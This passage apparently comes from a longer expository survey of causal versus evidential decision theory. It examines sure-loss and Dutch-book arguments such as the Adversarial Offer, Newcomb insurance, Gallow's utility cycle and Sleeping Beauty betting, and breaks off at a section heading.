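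On Monday he knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday if he gets the chance, though he may not know which. He isn't choosing that purchase now, so he treats it like tomorrow's weather, as a fact to predict from what he knows. He also knows that the box he takes will probably be empty. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, explains the general rule. A CDT agent values a possible future act as it would any other possible state of the world, using probabilities conditional on that act. It sets this evidence aside only for the options it has at present. For a buyer with the beliefs above, the value of the same purchase therefore changes twice:

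| When he considers buying B2 | Probability that B2 is full | Value of the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, supposing that he will buy it | 25% | −$0.25 |
| Tuesday, while choosing | 70% | +$1.10 |
| Tuesday, after paying | 25% | −$0.25 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer also imagine that the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account, beliefs and decision theory, makes Monday's decision for him. She pays the 20 cents to keep him away from the boxes. An EDT agent would also pay on Monday if he knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday. Paying is sensible given what the buyer will otherwise do, and the mistake is Tuesday's purchase. The farmer who paid a notary protected herself from a later choice too, but she got help with her harvest that she would otherwise have missed, while the buyer could have stayed away from the boxes for free.

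CDT agents also change their minds in Newcomb's problem once the predictor has made her prediction. According to Oesterheld and Conitzer, most decision theorists don't fault them for this, because the agent can no longer influence what goes into box B. EDT agents change their minds about transparent boxes when they see what is inside, which also gives them a reason. But here the seller has already made her prediction by Monday, and the buyer learns nothing about it overnight. The only difference on Tuesday is that buying a box has become his present choice. This seems more damaging to CDT than the loss of 20 cents, because the buyer lacks the usual excuse for changing his mind.

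A causalist could also doubt that Dutch books show much about rationality. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that some of the most influential arguments for maximising expected utility are Dutch books, and that it would be odd to follow such arguments that far and no further. Anyone who rejects all evidence from sequences of choices still has to deal with the original offer, which involves only one. (For the same reason, planning ahead could save the buyer his 20 cents but wouldn't stop him from buying a box when that is the only choice he faces.)

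### How good the forecast has to be

Perhaps nobody can predict a CDT agent well enough to run this shop. But the seller doesn't need to be right 75% of the time. If she left one box empty at random, a buyer who was sure to take a box would pick the empty one half the time. Suppose that she does slightly better and is right with probability 1/2 + ε. Let x be the amount she puts in each box that she expects him not to take. He is sure to buy if x/2 is more than $1, because at least one box looks 50% likely or more to be full. She makes money if (1/2 − ε) × x is less than $1. Both conditions hold when

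$2 < x < $2 / (1 − 2ε)

and some amount will satisfy this as long as ε is above zero.

| Seller's accuracy | Range for x | Example | The CDT buyer expects to gain at least | He actually loses, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $2 to $4 | $3 | 50 cents | 25 cents |
| 60% | $2 to $2.50 | $2.25 | 12.5 cents | 10 cents |
| 51% | $2 to $2.04 | $2.02 | 1 cent | 1 cent |

People find it hard to be completely unpredictable even when they try. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people. By October 2020 it had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61% more often than it lost. A buyer that is a deterministic program is even easier to predict, because a seller with its code can run it and see which box it takes. Someone who insists that CDT agents are unpredictable would have to say that no deterministic program can follow CDT.

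Defenders of CDT could also argue that the theory was never meant for situations like this, so its failure here doesn't count against it. Oesterheld and Conitzer expect few decision theorists to accept this defence, because the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which causalists have long treated as a showcase for their theory.

### An agent who can't stop changing his mind

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, has a more specific reason to doubt that anyone could predict a CDT agent in such cases. It comes from his analysis of *Newcomb insurance*, a problem in two steps by Arif Ahmed. An agent takes one box or two, as in Newcomb's problem, but here box B holds $100 or nothing and box A is always empty. Before he opens anything, he has to bet on whether the predictor foresaw his choice. Betting that she was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that she was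 wrong wins $75 or loses $25. His total winnings are:

| Plan | She predicted one box | She predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet that she was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet that she was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take two boxes, bet that she was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take two boxes, bet that she was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

If she is right 80% of the time, a CDT agent who has taken his boxes will bet that she was right. But whatever she predicted, taking one box and making that bet pays $50 less than taking two boxes and betting that she was wrong, and taking two boxes and making that bet pays $50 less than taking one and betting that she was wrong. Like the buyer on Monday and Tuesday, the agent makes a sequence of choices that he would reject as a whole. EDT agents do this too, since they take one box and bet that she was right. Ahmed wanted to show that causalists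 can't dismiss one-boxing merely because the one-boxer could have done better.

Neal considers a CDT agent who tries to choose among whole plans. If the agent leans towards taking two boxes and betting that the predictor was wrong, he starts to expect that she predicted two boxes, so taking one looks better, but once he leans towards one, two looks better again. Neal gives him a button that switches his choice, and a clock that will make the choice final at a moment he can't judge exactly. The agent keeps pressing the button, and his final choice depends on when he last pressed it, which might depend on an uncomfortable chair or a stray thought about dinner. His choice is effectively random, and Neal concludes that forbidding the agent to randomise amounts to forbidding him to use CDT. To be right even 80% of the time, a predictor would have to simulate his thoughts in detail.

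Neal asks whether this also rules out the Adversarial Offer but leaves the question open. The buyer's choice is unstable in the same way, so he might well waver between B1 and B2 until he runs out of time. But the seller needs only a slight edge, and the rock-paper-scissors results suggest that people who waver still choose in patterns. A deterministic program that wavers for a fixed number of steps will also stop at the same box every time the seller runs it.

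If she does predict the buyer by simulating him, he may wonder whether he is the simulation. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, explore what CDT recommends to agents with such doubts. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who thinks he is equally likely to be real or simulated has a causal reason to take one box. If he is simulated, his choice determines whether the predictor puts in the million, so one-boxing is worth

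0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

more than two-boxing. Cooper and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, CDT combined with suitable beliefs of this kind can endorse the policy that was best in advance.

They also say that their version of CDT works poorly when the agent can't randomise, and the Adversarial Offer shows why. Suppose the buyer expects to decline and thinks there is a 50% chance that he is the simulation. If he is real, his simulated self declined, so both boxes are full and buying one would gain him $2. If he is simulated, the real buyer will decline, so his choice won't affect what anyone earns. On average, buying a box therefore looks $1 better than declining, so he no longer wants to decline.

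### Tossing a coin

A buyer can beat the seller by choosing his box with a coin toss she can't predict. Even if she fills only one box, he picks the full one half the time and makes 50 cents on average. But as Oesterheld and Conitzer point out, a CDT agent never strictly prefers to toss the coin, because he values tossing at the average of the two boxes, which can't be more than the value of the better one. If the boxes look equally good to him, he may toss the coin, but he may just as well take whichever comes first in the alphabet, and then the seller can predict him again. She could also put an extra cent in B1 every time, and then it is unclear why he should regard the boxes as equally good.

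In an example of Ahmed's, which Solomon calls Dicing with Death, such a coin could save a man's life. It builds on an older problem, Death in Damascus, in which a man learns that he has an appointment with Death tomorrow. Death has foreseen whether he will be in Damascus or Aleppo, and will be waiting there. In Ahmed's version, the man can also let a coin pick the city, and Death can't foresee how it will land. Ahmed thinks the man should obviously use the coin and be willing to pay for it. A CDT agent would instead go to the city where he thinks Death is less likely to be, since he considers that at least as safe as using the coin. He therefore wouldn't pay for the coin, even though it is supposed to protect CDT agents from the seller.

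Solomon thinks it plausible that the man should be indifferent. If he picks a city himself, he is either certain to die or certain to live, and after deliberating he thinks these are equally likely. Using the coin only replaces this with an even chance of each. This fairly describes what the man believes while he is choosing. But everyone who picks a city himself dies, while half of those who use the coin live, and CDT disregards this evidence.

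The seller can also counter the coin by leaving both boxes empty whenever she predicts that the buyer will toss one. She then makes money from buyers who do. But a buyer who suspects this no longer knows that at least one box is full, so he may have good reason not to buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore have her watch him and empty both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing now causes him to lose about $1, so a CDT agent won't do it, and without the coin he buys a box for the original reasons. Alternatively, the seller could offer more money to buyers who fear that the boxes are empty. A buyer who thinks there is a 60% chance that both are empty will still take one if a full box holds more than $5.

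### When no choice is stable

Causalists can also apply the ratifiability test that some evidentialists use for the smoking lesion. In the Adversarial Offer, none of the buyer's three options still looks best once he has decided on it. If he has decided on B1, he expects the money to be in B2, and vice versa. If he has decided to buy nothing, he expects both boxes to be full. An even coin toss passes the test if the seller can't predict how it will land. It fails if she leaves both boxes empty for people she expects to toss, because someone who had decided to toss would then rather keep his dollar. A defender could suppose that the buyer can hide even the fact that he is tossing a coin, but Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the defender might as well deny that Newcomb's problem is possible.

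In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz argues that Oesterheld and Conitzer have criticised the wrong version of CDT. Their buyer relies on the probabilities he held before he began to deliberate. Schwarz prefers a version in which an act must have the highest expected value according to the agent's beliefs at the time of choice, when he can take his own leanings into account. Neither buying a box nor declining meets this standard, so the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer profits on average and does better than an EDT agent, so he has no reason to pay 20 cents on Monday.

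Even indecision is unstable if the seller can foresee it. Schwarz says buying nothing is still intuitively better than buying a box, and if so, the problem goes away. He also has some sympathy for the view that rationality doesn't determine what to do here. A buyer who expects to do something foolish on Tuesday could then reasonably pay on Monday to prevent it.

This is a good reply to the claim that every version of CDT recommends a purchase, but it is less helpful to a predictable buyer who still has to choose on Tuesday. It seems right that he should decline, but it is hard to see how a causalist can justify this. Whatever the buyer believes about the boxes, at least one of them looks worth 50 cents more than its price. The obvious reason not to buy it is that the boxes people buy are usually empty, but CDT rejects that evidential reasoning. Causalists also can't count on longer deliberation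 to bring them to the EDT agent's view. Khan argues that Huttegger's model of deliberation can reconcile the two theories in Death in Damascus only with further, questionable assumptions.

Schwarz finds an example of Gallow's more puzzling. An agent takes box A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one (A for B, B for C or C for A). A predictor has predicted which box he will end up with. She has put nothing in that box, $100 in the next one and a debt of $100 in the remaining one. Suppose he has taken A. If he expects to keep it, he thinks A is empty and B holds $100, so swapping would leave him $40 better off. If he expects to swap, he thinks A holds the debt and B is empty, so swapping still looks $40 better. He pays the $60 and usually ends up with an empty box. An EDT agent keeps A and usually breaks even.

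So even the version of CDT that Schwarz prefers clearly recommends paying at the second step. Gallow compares the agent's earlier and later selves to separate people who ruin a resource they share. Schwarz objects that such people must want different things, whereas both selves want to maximise the same total. He thinks the case is closer to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor fills the boxes in a way that favours EDT agents. An agent she expects to swap starts with a debt of $100, and one she expects to keep his box starts with nothing. This reply will satisfy people who accept the same defence of two-boxing, but anyone who can predict a CDT agent this well can still collect $60 from him.

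### Refusing a safe $40

The philosophers Jack Spencer and Ian Wells describe a relative of the Adversarial Offer, the *Frustrater*, in which an agent earns money by declining to gamble. He may take an envelope containing $40 or one of two boxes that hold $100 between them. If a predictor expected him to take one of the boxes, she put the $100 in the other. If she expected him to take the envelope, she put $50 in each box. A CDT agent must value at least one box at $50 or more, so he never takes the envelope, and he usually picks the empty box.

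Spencer later added an earlier choice between two rooms. In Room 1 the agent receives $35, and in Room 2 he faces the Frustrater. A CDT agent foresees that he would pick a box in Room 2 and probably get nothing, so he goes into Room 1, even though he could have taken the $40 in Room 2. Spencer argues that it is irrational to settle for a guaranteed amount when one could guarantee more. The agent makes the same kind of mistake as the buyer who pays on Monday, but he only misses out on an extra $5.

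Solomon suggests that people favour the envelope because they dislike risk, and that CDT can allow for this. He uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak in which agents may give the chance of a better outcome less weight than its probability. Suppose that an agent squares these probabilities, and thinks the predictor is 50% likely to have expected the envelope and 25% likely to have expected each box. Either box is then 75% likely to hold at least $50 and 25% likely to hold $100, so he values it at

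0.75² × $50 + 0.25² × $50 = $31.25

He prefers the envelope, and so he prefers Room 2. Solomon doesn't say whether this sort of caution is rational. He thinks that if it isn't, causalists can dismiss the intuition that favours the envelope, but he admits that this wouldn't explain why Room 1 seems wrong.

Applied to the Adversarial Offer, the same rule gives a buyer some protection. A box that is 50% likely to be full is now worth

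0.5² × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

to him, so he declines if both boxes look like that. But a seller who is right more than 75% of the time could put slightly over $4 in the boxes, which would tempt him and still make her a profit. Even with $3 boxes, he can't be confident that he will decline. If he were, he would think each box at least 75% likely to be full, and buying one would seem to gain him at least 69 cents. Solomon concedes a similar point about the envelope, since an agent who is sure enough that the predictor expected him to take it will prefer a box.

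Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a more cautious rule for the buyer. He uses several sets of probabilities, including one on which B1 is probably empty and one on which B2 is, and judges each option by the set that makes it look worst. Buying either box looks like a loss, so he declines on Tuesday and has no reason to pay on Monday. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two boxes are worth $1,000 more than one on every set of probabilities. However, the rule requires him to turn down both B1 and B2 even though he knows that at least one of them contains $3.

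## Bets offered after the agent has acted

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer lowers his estimate of a box's value as soon as he has paid for it. Someone who expects such a change can offer a bet after it happens. Ahmed's *Insurance* problem, as Casper presents it, starts from the smoking lesion problem, but here the lesion harms people only if they smoke. Smoking is worth 1 to an agent without the lesion and −1 to an agent with it, and not smoking is worth 0 to both. More than 75% of smokers have the lesion, compared with fewer than 25% of non-smokers.

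After the agent has chosen, but before he learns whether he has the lesion, a bookmaker offers him a bet. If he smoked, he can bet that he has the lesion, and if he didn't, he can bet that he hasn't. He wins 0.5 if he is right and loses 1.5 if he is wrong. If p is the probability that he is right, the bet is worth

p × 0.5 − (1 − p) × 1.5 = 2p − 1.5

which is positive when p is above 75%. Suppose that a bettor is right 80% of the time, whether or not he smoked. The agent has four plans, whose value to him depends on how likely he thinks the lesion is before he acts:

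| Plan | Payoff with lesion | Payoff without | Value if he starts at 40% | Value if he starts at 60% | Average for people who do this |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke and bet | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Smoke, don't bet | −1 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Don't smoke, bet | −1.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| Do neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a myopic CDT agent starts with a 40% probability of having the lesion. He expects smoking to be worth 0.2, so he smokes. He then treats his own smoking as evidence of the lesion, as he would anyone else's, and his probability of having it rises to 80%. He now expects the bet to be worth 0.1, so he takes it. If he has the lesion, he loses 1 from smoking and gains 0.5 from the bet. If he doesn't, he gains 1 from smoking and loses 1.5 on the bet. He loses 0.5 overall in both cases, but would have lost nothing by refusing both the cigarette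 and the bet.

A sophisticated CDT agent foresees that he will bet whatever he does, so he compares only the two plans that include the bet. If q is the probability he now gives to the lesion, not smoking and then betting is worth 0.5 − 2q, while smoking and then betting is worth −0.5. He therefore smokes when q is above one half. He thinks he probably has the lesion, but he knows that if he doesn't smoke, he will become confident that he doesn't have it and will bet on that. If he smokes, the later bet instead insures him against having the lesion. When q is 0.6, he accepts a certain loss of 0.5 to avoid an expected loss of 0.7 that only his own later bet could cause.

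A resolute CDT agent compares all four plans and carries out the best one. He never both smokes and bets, because doing neither leaves him 0.5 better off whether or not he has the lesion.

| Chooser | Starts at 40% | Starts at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Smokes and bets: loses 0.5 for certain | Doesn't smoke, bets: loses 1.5 or gains 0.5 |
| Sophisticated | Doesn't smoke, bets: loses 1.5 or gains 0.5 | Smokes and bets: loses 0.5 for certain |
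| Resolute | Smokes, doesn't bet: loses 1 or gains 1 | Does neither: 0 |

The resolute agent who starts at 40% avoids the certain loss, but on average he does worse than the agents who suffer it. Four in five people who smoke and decline the bet have the lesion, so they lose 0.6 on average. The bet is good for a smoker, so if CDT is mistaken here, the mistake is choosing to smoke, as an EDT agent would say. The EDT agent values each plan by the averages in the last column of the first table, so he doesn't smoke, takes the bet and gains 0.1 on average.

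These results also show that a "sophisticated" agent has to be one who forecasts his later bet and takes it as given. Casper instead equates "sophisticated" with "updateless" and describes the agent as facing one decision with four alternatives. Such an agent would do what the resolute one does and could never reach the certain loss. Yet Casper correctly reports that a sophisticated agent with a credence above one half smokes and bets, which follows only if the agent makes that forecast. Writers on Ahmed's work use the word this way. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* describes the sophisticated approach in Ahmed's 2014 book as beginning with the last choice. Weirich (2015), in a review of that book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, also solves a close relative of Insurance by working backwards.

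Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, argues that some losses like this refute CDT. He traces them to the idea that agents have a special view of the acts they are considering that leaves out evidence an observer can see. A friend who watched the agent reach for a cigarette would already think he probably had the lesion. The agent reaches the same conclusion a moment later, when its only effect is that he buys insurance.

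### Waiting until beliefs settle

Some causalists would say the myopic smoker acts too soon. They developed this answer partly to handle a case by the philosopher Andy Egan, in which an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them and is confident that he isn't one, but only a psychopath would press the button. Weirich cites a 2012 paper in which Joyce distinguishes principles for evaluating acts from principles for choosing them. With this distinction, a causalist can grant that pressing has the higher expected utility and still advise against it, because choosing to press would change the agent's estimate of what pressing would do.

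In *Escaping the Cycle* (2021), Gallow counts that paper and another by Joyce from 2018 as "deliberational" causal decision theory, in which the agent treats his own leaning towards an act as evidence and revises his estimates before acting.

Suppose the myopic smoker follows this advice. He starts with a 40% probability of having the lesion and leans towards smoking. The leaning is a sign of the lesion, so his probability rises, and once it passes 50%, not smoking looks better. His probability settles at 50%, where he is as likely to smoke as not and the two acts look equally good. He still has to do one or the other, and if he smokes, his probability jumps to 80% and he buys the bet, so deliberation makes his certain loss less frequent but doesn't rule it out.

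The same advice makes matters worse for a sophisticated agent who starts at 60%. Smoking and then betting already looks better to him than not smoking and then betting. As he leans towards smoking, his probability of having the lesion rises towards 80%, where not smoking and then betting looks worth −1.1. He therefore becomes more confident that he should smoke and settles on a plan that is certain to lose. An agent who starts at 40% settles just as firmly on not smoking.

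Causalists could also borrow the tickle defence. If the agent has already learned from his craving everything he could learn from smoking, his probability stays at 40% after he smokes, and he turns the bet down. Whether this removes the problem depends on how the lesion works. The defence is harder to use when a predictor forecasts the act itself.

### A button in place of a cigarette

Ahmed's *Psycho Insurance* has such a predictor. Schwarz's *A dutch book against CDT?* describes the case as follows. An agent can press a button or not. Pressing costs him $1 if the predictor expected him to press and gains him $1 if she didn't. Not pressing pays nothing. He can then bet that her prediction was right, which wins him $0.50 if it was and loses him $1.50 if it wasn't. The payoffs are the same as in Insurance, but they depend on whether she predicted that he would press instead of on whether he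 has the lesion.

The new version also makes the agent easier to exploit. A bookmaker who sold bets only to smokers would lose money, because she would have to pay the majority who have the lesion. Someone who ran both the button and the bet would collect 50 cents from everyone who pressed and bet, without looking at the prediction. Ahmed calls this a "diachronic Dutch Book", meaning a guaranteed loss that the agent builds up through choices made at different times.

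Schwarz replies that CDT needn't lead anyone into it. He supposes that the agent is almost certain the predictor is right and knows that he will take the bet. Three states of mind are then stable:

- If the agent has decided to press, he expects to lose $0.50 and thinks he would have lost $1.50 by leaving the button alone.
- If he has decided not to press, he expects to gain $0.50 and thinks that pressing would have lost him $0.50.
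- If he is evenly undecided, he expects to break even on average, and firmly choosing either act looks worse.

Schwarz prefers a version of CDT that requires the agent to settle on the best of these. The agent therefore doesn't press the button, takes the bet and gains 50 cents, just as an EDT agent would. Ahmed's argument needs an agent who thinks the predictor more likely than not expected him to press. In Schwarz's view, an agent may be 70% confident of this when he starts deliberating, but he shouldn't still be that confident when he acts, because by then he should have decided not to press.

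How he gets from 70% to that decision is less obvious. At 70%, pressing and betting loses $0.50, while leaving the button alone and betting appears to lose $0.90 on average. If he keeps adjusting his plan towards whatever looks better, he ends up pressing. He avoids this only if he instead compares the states in which his deliberation could end. Schwarz mentions two alternatives in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*: accepting every stable state, or accepting only those the agent could reach by a certain process of deliberation. An agent could still end up pressing under either alternative.

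Schwarz says in *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* that one stable state is better than another because it carries better news about the agent's options. An evidentialist will also notice that causalists object to EDT for choosing acts because they are good news. Causalists can answer that they consult the news only to decide between acts that are already stable on causal grounds, so they still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxing is never stable. That seems a fair answer, but it means that CDT avoids the 50-cent loss partly by using the kind of reasoning it was meant to replace.

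Schwarz has another argument, for causalists who accept every stable state. An agent who presses the button is confident that the predictor expected him to, so he thinks she would have been wrong if he hadn't pressed. It is unclear whether he would then have bet that she was right. Schwarz compares him to a two-boxer who imagines having taken only box B. The two-boxer knows that the box is empty, so he doesn't imagine opening it in the hope of a million dollars. If the agent at the button also imagines keeping his actual beliefs, he thinks he would have declined the bet and ended up with nothing. That is better than losing 50 cents, so pressing isn't stable after all.

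Schwarz doesn't claim that this is clearly the right way to imagine the alternative. An agent who actually didn't press the button would take that as evidence that the predictor had expected it, and would accept the bet. The argument therefore depends on distinguishing what the agent would do if he hadn't pressed from what people who don't press actually do. Anyone who reasons backwards from later choices has the same problem, because they have to say how an agent would reason after an earlier choice that he would never rationally make.

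### Whether a sequence can be irrational

Weirich accepts that a rational agent can lose. Because an agent directly controls only his current choice, Weirich would judge a sequence of choices by whether each one is rational. If each is, then so is the sequence, even if a different sequence would have left the agent better off. The rule against choosing an option that is worse than another in every case would then apply only to single acts.

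*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* supports this with a comparison to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners who both defect would have done better if both had cooperated, but neither can bring that about alone. Similarly, an agent who is deciding whether to press can't also choose now whether to bet, so he should treat his later bet as if someone else were going to make it.

This is a reasonable account of what a sophisticated agent can do when he cannot bind himself. But it is odd that he should have to guard against the later self who will make the bet, since that self has the same aims and has learned nothing surprising in the meantime. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* accepts that this is puzzling, and says that one would expect an agent's plans and choices to agree when his aims don't change and he revises his beliefs by Bayes' rule.

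*Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that the assumptions behind the charge that EDT and CDT are dynamically inconsistent would also imply that every theory satisfying two attractive postulates is inconsistent. If so, inconsistency alone gives an agent little reason to switch from CDT to another theory that satisfies them. It doesn't follow that every agent following such a theory can be made to lose money for certain.

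### Sixty dollars to swap boxes

The answers to Insurance rely on changing what the agent believes before he acts. Gallow's example of the three boxes, which he calls *Utility Cycle*, is a case in which no change of belief would help. The predictor has filled the boxes as follows:

| She expected him to end up with | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| B | −$100 | $0 | $100 |
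| C | $100 | −$100 | $0 |

If an amount is negative, he has to pay it. The predictor is right 80% of the time, and when she is wrong, she is equally likely to have named either of the other boxes.

In Gallow's example, the agent tells an assistant which box he wants, and the assistant then offers to bring him the next one instead for $60. If he asks for A, he can now have only A or B. Schwarz calls the decision problem that includes this offer *Utility Cycle with Switching*.

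Let a be the agent's probability that he will stay with A. Since he will otherwise end up with B, he thinks the predictor expected each box with probability

A: 0.8a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.7a

B: 0.1a + 0.8(1 − a) = 0.8 − 0.7a

C: 0.1

CDT then values his two options at

Keep A: $100 × 0.1 − $100 × (0.8 − 0.7a) = $70a − $70

Swap for B: $100 × (0.1 + 0.7a) − $100 × 0.1 − $60 = $70a − $60

Swapping looks $10 better whatever a is. He would pay any fee below $70, or any fee below $100 if the predictor never erred.

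Before he named a box, he had no reason to prefer B to A. If he thought he was equally likely to end up with any of the three, each was worth nothing on average. By asking for A, he ruled out C, and when only A and B remain, B always looks better. The same thing happens whichever box he names. Knowing about the offer beforehand doesn't help him, because he can foresee that he will accept it but can't name a box that would stop him.

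Waiting until the agent's beliefs have settled doesn't help either. Gallow's argument uses only a principle he calls Minimal CDT, which requires an agent choosing between two acts to take the one that would look better whichever act he had decided on. Gallow lists Joyce among the causalists who accept it. So someone who can explain why a careful causalist wouldn't press Ahmed's button may still have to pay the assistant.

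After the agent pays, his new box has an 80% chance of being empty, a 10% chance of holding $100 and a 10% chance of holding a bill for $100. The box is worth nothing on average, so his average loss is the $60 fee. If the predictor never errs, he loses $60 every time. He could have asked for B at the start and kept it.

He will also pay $60 to change the order in which someone offers him the boxes. Suppose he can take A now or choose between B and C later. He knows he would choose C later, and he prefers A to C, so he takes A. If he can instead take B now or choose between A and C later, he knows he would choose A later, and he prefers B to A, so he takes B. He therefore pays to have B come first, even though with A first he could have had B for nothing by turning down A and then C.

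The agent prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, so his preferences form a cycle. This recalls a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, in which a diner orders steak over chicken, then switches to chicken on hearing that there is also fish. The fish shouldn't matter, and it seems that the third box shouldn't either. Gallow argues that the box does matter, because A beats C and C beats B, which gives the agent a reason to favour A over B that he lacks when C is unavailable. On this view, a choice between two of the boxes isn't simply a smaller part of the choice among three, so the agent hasn't contradicted himself. Gallow admits that the agent still loses the $60.

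A resolute agent wouldn't lose the $60. In a comment on Schwarz's blog, Gallow lists six plans, in each of which the agent names one of the boxes and then either keeps it or swaps. Each plan that includes swapping is $60 worse than naming the final box at the start and keeping it, so an agent who chose a whole plan would never choose one that includes swapping. He would have trouble choosing which box to keep, since deciding on any of them would make the next one look better. But if he somehow broke the tie and then stuck to his plan, the assistant would earn nothing.

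### Whether earlier and later selves are like separate people

Gallow accepts that causalists will lose this money and defends them anyway. He points out that EDT agents lose money in other sequences of choices, such as the one Wells devised. He relies more on comparing the agent's earlier and later selves to people who ruin a shared resource in a *tragedy of the commons*. Each self chooses rationally, but the two can't coordinate, and the result is bad for both. An agent who could bind his later self would avoid the loss.

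Gallow doesn't use the standard causalist excuse that the predictor gave the agent poorer opportunities, because someone indifferent between the boxes would find the same amounts in front of him and keep the $60. He also accepts that if losing money over a sequence of choices doesn't show that an agent is irrational, as his defence claims, causalists can't use Wells's example against EDT. If rationality requires an agent to stick to a good plan, as defenders of resolute choice think, supporters of either theory can adopt that requirement and avoid the losses.

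Schwarz agrees that a bad result doesn't necessarily show that any single choice was irrational, but he rejects the comparison with herders who share a pasture, because both selves want the same total. Herders who cared only about their combined profit wouldn't add an animal that did more harm than good.

Schwarz seems right about the commons, but people who share a goal can still fail to coordinate. In Psycho Insurance, the agent's earlier self chooses whether to press and his later self chooses whether to bet. Suppose the predictor expected him to press, and he presses and bets, losing $0.50. He would have lost $1.50 if he had bet without pressing, $1 if he had pressed without betting, and nothing if he had done neither. Each self does the best he can given what the other does, although they want the same outcome.

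This fits Gallow's own case less well. Suppose the predictor foresaw that the agent would ask for A and swap it for B. Box A then contains the bill, B is empty and C holds $100. The later self did well to swap, since he lost $60 instead of $100. But the earlier self, knowing that a swap would follow, should have asked for B. The later self would then have traded it for C, leaving the agent $40 ahead. Whichever box the agent asked for, he would have done better to ask for a different one, provided that the predictor foresaw his choices. He would therefore always want to change his first choice, so this isn't a case of two good choices that add up to a bad one.

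Schwarz compares this case to Newcomb's problem, since the predictor treats EDT agents better. But he concedes that CDT agents don't, strictly speaking, have worse options at the start, which weakens the comparison. In Newcomb's problem, the one-boxer usually has an extra million dollars in front of him. Here everyone has one box with $100, one empty box and one with a bill for $100, and the CDT agent finds the bill in his own box because the predictor expected him to pay to get rid of it.

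The two philosophers also discussed what the agent learns by naming a box. Schwarz at first thought that someone who picked a box at random, without knowing which, should keep it. On that view, the agent pays $60 to swap only after learning his box's letter, even though he would pay whatever the letter was. Schwarz later argued that the agent should want to swap even before he learns the letter. If the predictor expected him to swap, his box holds the $100 and the next one is empty. If she expected him to keep his box, it is empty and the next one holds the $100. On this reasoning, learning the letter doesn't change his mind, but he is willing to pay $60 to swap boxes he can't tell apart.

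## Choices repeated by an agent that forgets or has copies

An agent that has lost its memory, or that has identical copies, may not know which choice it is making. The standard example is the *Sleeping Beauty* problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga set out in 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her briefly on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her briefly on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows all this, but she can't tell what day it is when she wakes. The problem is to decide how likely she should then think it is that the coin landed heads.

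*Halfers* answer 1/2, because that was Beauty's answer on Sunday and she learns nothing about the coin from waking up, which she knew would happen however it landed. *Thirders* answer 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of the wakings would follow heads. Elga's argument supposes that they toss the coin on Monday night, which doesn't affect when they wake her. If Beauty is told that it is Monday, she knows the toss is still to come, so she should consider heads and tails equally likely. Given tails, she has no reason to think it is Monday rather than Tuesday. The three possible wakings are therefore equally likely, and the coin lands heads in only one of them.

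*Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* (Briggs 2009) turns the two answers into general rules. A halfer gives each possible course of events the probability it would have for someone who ignored the question of what day it is. A thirder multiplies that probability by the number of wakings in that course of events that Beauty can't tell apart from her present waking, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The thirder's rule is the self-indication assumption from Yudkowsky's example of the red and green rooms.

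### Two bets that cost a halfer $2

The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock tried to settle the question with a sure loss. With the amounts that Casper uses, a bookmaker offers Beauty one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes:

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −$13 | +$16 |
| Monday | +$11 | −$9 |
| Tuesday | She is asleep | −$9 |
| Total if she accepts every bet | −$2 | −$2 |

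On Sunday everyone agrees that the coin is fair, so the first bet is worth 0.5 × $16 − 0.5 × $13 = $1.50 and Beauty accepts it. Suppose that she is a halfer and follows CDT. When she wakes, she can't affect what she does on the other day, if there is another day, so she leaves that bet out of the comparison. The bet in front of her is worth

0.5 × $11 − 0.5 × $9 = +$1

She accepts it every time and loses $2 however the coin lands.

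An EDT agent with the same beliefs refuses. As Arntzenius pointed out in 2002, before Hitchcock published his bets, such an agent takes her present choice as evidence of what she does at the other waking, where her reasons are exactly the same. If the coin landed tails, accepting now means accepting twice, so the bet is worth

0.5 × $11 − 0.5 × $18 = −$3.50

A thirder who follows CDT also refuses. She gives heads a probability of 1/3, so she values the bet at 1/3 × $11 − 2/3 × $9 = −$2.33.

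The bookmaker must not know what day it is, so Hitchcock has him sleep, wake and forget along with Beauty. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern proposed a pair of bets against thirders that does not meet this requirement. On the first bet, made on Sunday, Beauty would win $15 on heads or lose $15 on tails. On the second, made when she wakes, she would lose $20 on heads or win $10 on tails. If the bookmaker offers the second bet only on Monday, she can tell from the offer that it is Monday, so her probability of heads returns to 1/2 and she refuses. If he offers it on Tuesday too, she comes out $5 ahead on tails.

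### Matching beliefs to a decision theory

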